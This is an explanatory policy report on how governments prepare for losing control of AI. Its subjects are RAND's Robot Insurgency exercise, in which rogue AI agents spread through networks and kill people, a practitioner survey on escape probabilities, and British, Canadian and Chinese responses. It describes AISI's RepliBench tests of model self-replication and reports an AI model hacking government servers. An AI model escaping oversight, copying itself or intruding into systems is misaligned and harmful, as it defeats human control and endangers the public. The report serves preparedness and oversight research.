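Congress told the Pentagon's AGI committee to study whether people could override an advanced AI system. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit that has long advised the US military, had already looked at a later stage of the problem, when AI agents have escaped and people have died. They ran a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months in 2025 and published the results that October in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Players could not settle on a response until they knew who was behind the attack, and they particularly wanted to know whether it was China.

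### Two hours as the president's advisers

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the players on events, their fictional staff offered courses of action, and they discussed what to recommend.

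In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government cannot work out who is responsible. Its options include military action against states that may be involved and a shutdown of digital systems.

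The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

The researchers designed the scenario to cover both a state's use of AI for a huge cyberattack and a loss of control over powerful AI. They reasoned that a rogue agent would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. Its early moves could therefore look like a hostile government's.

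### One attack and three incompatible responses

In every run the players debated who was the most likely culprit, and their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
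| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to work closely with it to secure both countries' networks.

Smith and colleagues did not estimate the harm a wrong choice would do, but the scenario suggests what it could be. If the president mobilised against China when the agents belonged to nobody, the United States would lose the help it most needed and risk war with a nuclear power that had not attacked it. If the president sought China's help when China was responsible, American officials might tell the attacker which of their systems were failing and give it time to move on Taiwan. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because the agents spread during the week between the two turns.

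The choice may be less clear-cut than the table suggests. Players also feared that China or another state would exploit the crisis without having caused it, and asked for ways to deter this. An American president might therefore have to deter China and cooperate with it in the same week.

### Tracing an attack that nobody ordered

*Attribution*, or working out who or what caused an attack, can be slow even when a government is behind it. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House did not publicly blame the Russian military until the following February. Governments often know more than they announce, but RAND's players received a confirmed answer within a week. NotPetya also shows that damage in many countries, like that in RAND's scenario, does not rule out a state attacker.

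An AI agent makes attribution harder because investigators have to establish two separate facts. The players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate. An agent might escape from a Chinese laboratory even if nobody in Beijing had ordered an attack. China would then be the source of the harm but not an attacker, and neither mobilisation nor simple partnership would be an obvious response. Or a criminal might have launched an agent that a Californian company built for another purpose.

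An American company might also have lost control of its system. Washington would then have to tell Beijing that American software was attacking Chinese networks, and convince it that nobody in the US government had ordered the attack. This would be the clearest case of self-inflicted risk. Smith and colleagues do not say who made the agents in their scenario, so players could discuss a "rogue AI agent" without deciding whether it came from their own side.

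Much of the evidence would be privately held. Players recognised that the government would have limited means of observing the agents and would need information from the owners of affected networks. They also noted that most AI experts work for companies. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, similarly found that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share. They suggested using public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information. That might help before a crisis, but a company that suspects that its own model is killing people has strong reasons to wait until it is certain before telling anyone.

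Officials in Beijing would face the same problem. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out proposals from the American researcher Melanie Sisson and the Chinese researcher Tianjiao Jiang, who took part in a long-running dialogue between experts from the two countries. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts warned that either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Jiang described how one country's defensive AI could react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

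Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing, so the caller would need to offer evidence, or the two sides would need some trust already. The other side would also have to answer the call. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman expects Chinese officials to wait until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which could take days or longer. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, although the subject became hard to avoid in September 2026. During President Xi's visit to Washington that month, news broke that an OpenAI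 model had hacked into Australian government servers, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026).

### What players would do whatever the cause

Since attribution might take too long, RAND's players looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They called these "no-regret" options and settled on three:

- strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems
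- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures would limit the damage while investigators worked. But Chinese officials could mistake them for preparations for war, because a country planning to start one would also protect its military communications first. Promptly explaining the measures to Beijing might reduce that danger, if the two governments had a working channel.

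The players also doubted that they could carry out a shutdown. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines but did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. For infrastructure, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general to show them what to unplug first. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, because an intruder who controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Many of the robots might be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Two groups worried about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

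### The capabilities they found missing

Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities from the discussions:

1. A way to shut down selected machines, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them.
2. Rapid analysis of AI models, including who owns them and whether an attack was an accident.
3. Options for deterring states that might exploit the crisis.
4. A means of counterattacking the rogue agents.
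5. Communications that the agents had not compromised.
6. Backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.
7. A back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, which officials would set up before any crisis.

The second and seventh bear most directly on the choice between confronting China and working with it. The players wanted the analysis quickly, and some thought the government might have to borrow the expertise from AI companies. They wanted the back channel early so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

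Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they treated the agents as an enemy, much as the Los Alamos researchers later recommended. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and could also knock out hospitals and power stations. They also wanted an analysis of the agents' motives, in the hope of communicating with them, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Two groups argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

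Many players suspected that none of this would be enough, because agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop. An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), gives their pessimism some support. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, and it describes firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient. It also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials could lose their best chance to respond while debating whether they had an emergency.

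That makes it more important to prevent an escape, yet nothing on the players' list would have stopped a company from releasing the agents. This is partly because RAND's researchers, who expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, asked players chiefly how to respond to one. Somani and colleagues paid more attention to the earlier stages. They suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents, and that developers build "safety cases", documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

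The list also does not specify which official would be in charge. Players wanted a detailed response plan in place before any crisis, but neither the seven capabilities nor the five plans that Smith and colleagues describe would give any one person the authority to order a shutdown.

One of those five plans puts speed in conflict with control. In every run, at least some players wanted to be able to develop and deploy AI for cyber defence rapidly during an attack. They may have been right that people could not keep up with hostile agents unaided. But a defensive agent built in a hurry and connected to critical networks could itself escape control. Smith and colleagues do not report that any player asked how to test such a system first.

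### Who played, and how much four runs can establish

The numbers below are player places, as RAND recorded them:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

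Current or former officials held 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled most of the places in the first three. The officials included former deputy secretaries, and RAND invited serving officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Commerce and the Treasury. The sample is therefore a weak guide to how a real Principals Committee would behave. But the question of who was responsible came up in all four runs, including the last, which had no analysts, so interest in it was not limited to researchers.

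The question was likely to come up, because RAND deliberately withheld the cause in the first turn and invited players to discuss attribution. It would have been more revealing to know how many players blamed China before they learned the truth, but Smith and colleagues did not count initial guesses. They also had no comparison group that received different evidence about the same attack. The exercise gives good reason to think that misattribution would be harmful, but it does not indicate how often officials would make that mistake.

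RAND could find out by asking each player to write down, before any discussion, how likely each cause seemed, and by giving some groups clearer technical evidence than others. Smith and colleagues suggested something close to the second step, a rerun in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. The newest report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), instead draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption.

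There are also smaller reasons for caution. The researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and RAND's own analysts decided from notes which issues had mattered most. Some of the funding came from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. RAND's Rich Girven has described the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and four short discussions are better suited to preparedness than to prediction.

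### Scenarios with a known rival or a human accident

Robot Insurgency was one of nine scenarios that RAND had used across 52 sessions by October 2025. In another, Cyber Surprise, the danger is a Chinese capability, so players have to decide how to deal with China but don't first have to work out whether the threat comes from a state.

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario also begins with China, as American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed the safety risks were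 willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the evidence is too thin to settle the cause. An adviser who already thinks of AI danger as coming from China might similarly find a Chinese attack the most plausible explanation, and one who worries about rogue AI might be too quick to rule out China. A count of advisers' first guesses about the cause would have helped to test this.

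*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run ten times with 119 participants. The exercise also centres on an accident, but people lose control of a virus rather than an AI. Someone misuses an AI model to design the virus, which escapes and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict the models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whether a release was accidental or deliberate.

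Legislators have rehearsed the more familiar danger, a confrontation with a known rival. In July 2026 the think tank CSIS ran an exercise for members of two House committees, one of which exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how a bipartisan group played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent played the Chinese government, so the members knew from the start who they were facing.

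## What 111 national security practitioners say they fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports beliefs about AI collected from 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. RAND did not record such beliefs from its players before each exercise. Most of the practitioners put misuse by adversaries among the worst threats from AI, and most saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would escape human control within ten years. That estimate is far more definite than anything their agencies have published.

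About 87 percent of the respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of those had worked at the Pentagon, a third in the Executive Office of the President and a fifth for an intelligence agency. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries. They confidentially answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

### Two questions, two pictures

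| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which are the top three threats from AI to US national security? | Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons: 72% |
| | Automated disinformation: 51% |
| | Security flaws in AI systems: 39% |
| | People gradually ceding agency to AI: 39% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median estimate: 33% |
| | Middle half of estimates: 15% to 75% |
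| | Share who said 10% or more: 87% |

The two results are compatible because a ranking does not measure how large a danger is. Suppose an official thinks there is a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI but is almost certain that a hostile state will use AI to attack American networks. The official would put misuse first and might leave loss of control out of the top three. Many respondents must have reasoned roughly this way. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent gave loss of control a 10 percent chance or more and still left "ceding agency" out of their top three.

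The options in the ranking also differed in breadth. Adversarial misuse covers everything from a stolen password to a designed virus. Ceding agency means people gradually handing over decisions, so a respondent who feared an AI system suddenly breaking out might not have chosen it.

The word "threat" may have suggested an enemy to respondents. When the researchers asked instead about the risks of using AI in the military, the order changed. The top risk was AI that speeds up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them, which 62 percent of respondents put in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came next, ahead of the danger that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority. American systems could cause either of the top two harms without an enemy's involvement, though an enemy's speed might be the reason for fielding them.

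Among news reports on the survey, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) led with the probability estimates, while Cybersecurity Dive led with slow responses and gaps in the law.

### How far to trust the 33 percent

The median is easy to misread. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, presents it as the share of respondents, 33 percent, who expected AI to escape control. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead researcher as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but at least half put the chance at one in three or less. The median also hides deep disagreement. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with about a quarter of respondents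 saying 15 percent or less and another quarter saying 75 percent or more.

It is unclear what event the practitioners had in mind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it only as AI operating "outside human control". The press release adds "with no way to regain it", which is much stricter. An AI agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon before somebody switches it off would fit the first description but not the second. Neither description specifies how many systems would have to escape or how much damage they would do.

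Many respondents seem to think AI could escape control without killing millions of people. Asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people before 2050, only 26 percent answered 10 percent or more, although the question covered a longer period and included deliberate attacks. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. In the terms of Stix and colleagues, these respondents may have been picturing "bounded" loss of control, or even a "deviation" that somebody contains.

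Evidence also suggests that security officials overestimate the chance of whatever they are asked about. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements that the officials thought 90 percent likely were true only about 60 percent of the time. Friedman also compared answers to opposite versions of the same question. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but they consistently came to more.

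The Institute's researchers could run the same check by asking half of a new sample how likely AI is to stay under human control for the next ten years. If the two averages totalled well over 100 percent, the original estimates would probably be too high. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements, so a short exercise beforehand might help too. But Friedman could compare many of their answers with known facts, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about 2036.

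AI specialists' answers also vary with a question's wording. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there’s a chance AI could destroy humanity* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the share who saw more than a 10 percent chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment ranged from 41 to 51 percent, depending on how the question was put. A 10-point shift would not erase the 87 percent result, but it is a reason not to treat 33 percent as precise.

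### Risk above their own limit

The survey was inspired by Arthur Compton, who was said to have set a limit on the risk he would accept before building an atomic bomb. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, then said how much of that risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35 percent of respondents would accept a risk of less than 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

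The survey's best-known finding compares these answers. It is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit, but only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Their answers work out as follows:

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Above their own limit | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range as their limit | 9 | 16% |
| Below their own limit | 22 | 39% |

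The 34 people at or above their limit are about three in ten of all participants. The middle row is ambiguous because respondents chose from probability ranges, so someone whose two answers fell in the same range could have been slightly over or under their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in a heading that "most experts" placed the risk above their threshold, which their own figures contradict.

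Even so, 25 experienced people think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should. By Compton's reasoning, they should want the work to stop or at least slow down. The respondents as a whole were much less decided. Asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent chose "balanced", 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. In a foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the Institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe this as a tilt towards caution, but safety led speed by about three people.

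Some of the 25 people over their own limit may believe that slowing down would only let China take the lead. The Institute could test this by publishing how all 25 answered the question about speed.

Only 10 percent of respondents wanted to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Such AI is close to what the USCC asked Congress to race for in 2024. Sixty-one percent supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent opposed them.

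### In nuclear matters, a mistake worries them more than an attack

Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered extra questions about nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, and 21 percent took a positive view. When ranking the risks, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI in their top three. The same share also put *automation bias* there, which *Algorithm Aversion Among United States Military Academy Cadets* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines as relying too heavily on a computer's recommendations. The worry here was about officers who have only minutes to decide.

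In their written answers, respondents most feared that a false warning during a crisis would lead someone to use nuclear weapons by mistake. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the dreaded scenario is "accidental, rather than adversarial", but they give no count of these answers. The two are not always separable. Some respondents mentioned spoofed data, which an enemy might plant to make an early-warning system report missiles that aren't there. Others worried that a weaker nuclear state would build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctioned.

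These fears are mostly about malfunction and misplaced trust, closer to the Patriot battery's failure in 2003 than to an AI with aims of its own. Ninety-six percent of all respondents agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft ban would make that law, but it would not address the fear of a false warning.

Of the 42 specialists who answered the cybersecurity questions, none were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

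### Who answered, and who paid

The Institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to those who finished. This is a reasonable way to reach busy officials, but not to get a representative sample. About 85 percent of respondents worked on the risks and opportunities of AI, and 93 percent had taken part in AI policy or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who think AI is an important policy issue. A logistics officer or an analyst of Russian politics might have given quite different answers or declined to guess.

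The bias probably raises the estimates of loss of control, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it. It may be smaller than this suggests, because some of the people in AI policy who took part promote military AI. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which tends to favour those near the top.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded and partnered in the survey, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its interest in the subject shaped the project from the beginning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), published six months before the survey opened, lists a "catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among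 the project's topics.

A funder with that agenda might have preferred other results, such as a clear majority for safety over speed or a higher estimate of extinction. Its involvement is more likely to have influenced which questions were asked, and perhaps who accepted an invitation, than how people answered.

### What other surveys add

No other 2025 or 2026 survey of officials appears to have asked for the probability of losing control of AI, so nothing directly confirms or contradicts the 33 percent figure.

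The nearest comparison is with AI experts outside government. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died, which may help explain why the experts sound much more pessimistic than the practitioners.

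Research on military personnel has mostly dealt with trust in AI tools. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), for instance, tested what makes officers at two American war colleges trust AI in strategic decisions. A study of military cadets, which Defense One (2026) reported in May, comes closer to the Institute's subject. Cadets were about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences of AI, yet 80 percent of them called the technology exciting, compared with 62 percent of the public. This fits the Institute's finding that people in the security world can be both enthusiastic about AI and alarmed by it. The study doesn't show whether the cadets feared their own systems or an enemy's.

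### If officials worry more than their agencies' documents suggest

The respondents rank adversaries at the top, much as their institutions' published documents do. Their answers differ from those documents when someone asks them for a numerical probability. Officials rarely have to give one in public, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that national security experts often keep their assessments of probability vague. The lack of an estimate in the annual threat assessment is therefore weak evidence that its writers consider loss of control unlikely.

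Respondents wrote that no framework exists for turning a warning sign into a decision, and 59 percent named slow response as one of the main gaps in defending against AI threats. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes similar problems of understaffing and poor coordination in the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

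The Pentagon could cheaply find out whether its own people share the respondents' view by putting the question, with a precise definition of loss of control, to a random sample of officers and civilian staff. It could include the results in its report on AGI, due to Congress in January 2027. A typical answer near 1 percent would suggest that the Institute's figure mostly reflects whom it invited. If the typical answer were 10 percent or more, the department would have to explain why it tells commanders, in its January strategy, to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

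## How security bodies in Britain, Canada and China treat loss of control

Like American agencies, security bodies in Britain, Canada and China worry mainly about enemies, and the Chinese Communist Party also worries about threats to its own rule. But officials or their advisers in all three countries have described AI dangers that could arise without an enemy, often more plainly than the American threat assessment does. Such statements show little commitment unless a government backs them with staff, tests or legal powers.

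### What the head of MI5 said about autonomous AI

*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), the annual public speech by the director general of Britain's domestic security service, dealt mostly with terrorists and hostile states when he gave it in October 2025. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. Over the previous year, MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran, and the number of people it was investigating for state threat activity had risen by 35 percent. McCallum turned to AI near the end, calling it "one last risk I can't ignore".

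McCallum began the AI passage of his speech by describing how terrorists use AI for propaganda and for choosing targets, and how states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks. He then praised MI5's own tools, which search images for guns and messages for signs of an assassination plot. He turned last to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This last part takes up about 130 of the speech's roughly 2,500 words.

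Those words are more precise than the American agencies' remark about keeping "control of the machines", which also covered people who misuse AI. McCallum added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it, so his warning extends to malfunctions. He said MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about the problem.

He did not say whose systems might escape. He raised them right after mentioning MI5's "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", which makes them sound like the next kind of enemy, much as the Los Alamos researchers saw them. He also did not discuss what would happen if one of MI5's own tools failed.

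The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the risk from rogue AI, but McCallum gave little evidence of this. He said that people would expect such organisations to be "thinking deeply" about the future, and that "We're on the case." He announced no team, budget or deadline for the work, although in the same speech he announced a new centre to help vulnerable young people drifting towards extremist violence. His agency may have a team that it hasn't disclosed, but outsiders can't check.

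### The AI Security Institute and its new name

Better evidence of British effort comes from the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its researchers test frontier models, sometimes before their release. In February 2025 ministers gave it its current name and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people build weapons, hack computers or commit crimes. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

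The change moved the institute towards dangers that come from people, but it did not end the work on loss of control. In April 2025 the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself without help, which would make it harder to switch off. The researchers divided the job into four abilities:

1. obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
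2. installing a copy on another computer
3. acquiring money or computing power
4. keeping the copy running for a long time

They then set models tasks that drew on each ability. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts at a task. Models of that time could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The tests measured what models could do when told to, so they are not evidence that any model would try to copy itself unprompted.

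In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project and the tests are a firmer commitment than anything in McCallum's speech. But the government gave the institute no legal power to demand a model from a company or stop its release. If its researchers found that a model could escape, they could warn the company and ministers but could not order anyone to switch it off.

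### Britain's strategy and its list of emergencies

The British government's National Security Strategy of June 2025 has three aims: security at home, strength abroad, and more "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". AI matters mainly to the third, as a technology in which Britain hopes to gain an advantage. The strategy's outlook is similar to that of the American orders, but it contains nothing as blunt as Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment.

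The government also publishes a National Risk Register, which estimates how likely various emergencies are and how much damage they would do. The January 2025 edition covers sudden events such as terrorist attacks, pandemics and power failures. A separate analysis, published that July, covers slower "chronic" risks, including AI.

The chronic risk category suits the gradual effects of AI on jobs or public trust, but not the sudden escape of an AI system. Emergency planners prepare for sudden events by imagining a bad case and working out who would do what. They can't do this for a chronic risk, which has no single event to rehearse. Officials could add a loss-of-control incident to the register alongside cyberattacks, which would also force them to choose a department to lead the response.

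### Canadian analysts started with the technology

In May 2023, two years before McCallum spoke, Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat drew up a two-page inventory of AI risks that put the risk from the technology itself ahead of the risk from Canada's enemies. The secretariat is part of the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The Foreign Interference Commission (2024), a public inquiry, later released the document.

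The first page is mostly about AI itself. The analysts wrote that AI systems "cannot yet be reliably tested or validated", that developers do not fully know how their own systems operate, and that competition was creating a "race mentality". They judged the risks to be "inherent" and made worse by hostile groups. On the second page they described what states, extremists and criminals would do with AI, from spreading disinformation to making weapons. They also warned there that unpredictable autonomous systems could cause accidents or "unintended escalatory action".

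The Canadians explained some causes of the "dangerous outcomes" that the American threat assessment had only mentioned that year. But they were describing unreliable technology rather than a system that resists its operators, and they didn't propose a remedy or say who should carry one out.

### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office held a one-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by CIGI researchers Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the exercise worked.

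They started with three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many companies or states lead the field. These produced 30 combinations, and they chose five, all set in 2030. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Who controls the most advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
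| AI Stall | Many companies, with AI little better than today's | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Many companies and states, with AI just short of AGI | Accidents, an arms race, and people gradually handing over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states, each with a superintelligence | War between them |
| Hyperpower | One company or state with a superintelligence | Global tyranny |
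| Rogue Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction or permanent loss of power |

The participants did not formally rank loss of control against rivals' use of AI, and their comments were mixed. Those who discussed the rogue scenario concluded that nothing could justify risking humanity's future on an uncontrolled superintelligence. They expected events to move faster than officials could decide, so they prioritised international agreements to prevent the scenario. Some considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy the world's electronics, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. RAND's players also considered using such pulses, on a smaller scale.

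Participants were at least as gloomy about a superintelligence that only China controlled. Some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits. They did debate the benefits of one that only the United States controlled. They thought the greatest danger in that case was nuclear war, perhaps because an adversary might strike before the American lead became too large. Several described the United States as an ally whose values Canada shared.

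The speakers who made the remark about China may not have meant that a hostile government is worse than a machine that exterminates everyone, though that is its literal meaning. The exercise used breakout groups, so they were probably reacting to the scenario in front of them rather than comparing it with the one about rogue AI. The list of shared risks in the closing session began with too few people controlling superintelligence and did not mention loss of control by name.

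Treating a Chinese superintelligence as the worst case also assumes that China could control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought human control of a superintelligence "highly unlikely", at least if one arrives soon. They included controllable ones in their scenarios because some companies and policymakers hope to build them. If their doubts are right, neither Beijing nor Washington would control its own superintelligence for long. The Chinese superintelligence that most alarmed some participants would then go rogue, and it would matter much less which country owned it.

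Cass-Beggs and da Mota were also unusually clear about the conflict between speed and control. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, a country falls behind its competitors if it adopts too little AI, but adopting too much makes its critical systems fragile and may hand over decisions it can't take back. They doubted that any country could keep to a sensible middle course alone, because its rivals would face the same pressure. They proposed that governments agree on limits and prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable.

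### What Canada can do about AI built elsewhere

The Privy Council Office's part in the exercise does not commit the Canadian government to the recommendations, which are the report's own. The office may simply have wanted its officials to hear the arguments. More than thirty MPs and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research group. Their support also commits them to little until they vote on a law or a budget.

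The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which handles the technical side, opened in November 2024 under the industry department, with C$50 million over five years. But a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The country's signals intelligence agency, Communications Security Establishment Canada, refers in its AI strategy to "highly trained and expert humans-in-the-loop", the kind of safeguard Danzig trusted least.

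The Network for Strategic Analysis argues that Canada needs to plan for AGI even if it never builds one. It is right, because an AI system that escaped from a Californian data centre could reach Canadian networks within minutes, and the people able to shut it down at the source would be in California. Canada can't slow the race to build AGI because it isn't taking part, but it can decide which systems its own agencies buy, prepare for an emergency and press the Americans and Chinese to agree on limits.

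### China's white paper and the several meanings of "controllable"

In May 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper on national security, *China's National Security in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as "double-edged", with "unpredictable risks and challenges" for every country. Officials wrote that China had established a system to regulate and assess AI safety and was speeding up work on AI legislation.

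The Chinese white paper expresses more concern about other countries. It accuses Western forces of trying to encircle China and says that the pursuit of absolute security leads to "security dilemmas", but it does not apply this to China's own conduct. *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025) points out that the white paper is specific about foreign threats and vaguer about domestic ones. It also notes that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication, which is a reason not to treat this one as a candid internal assessment.

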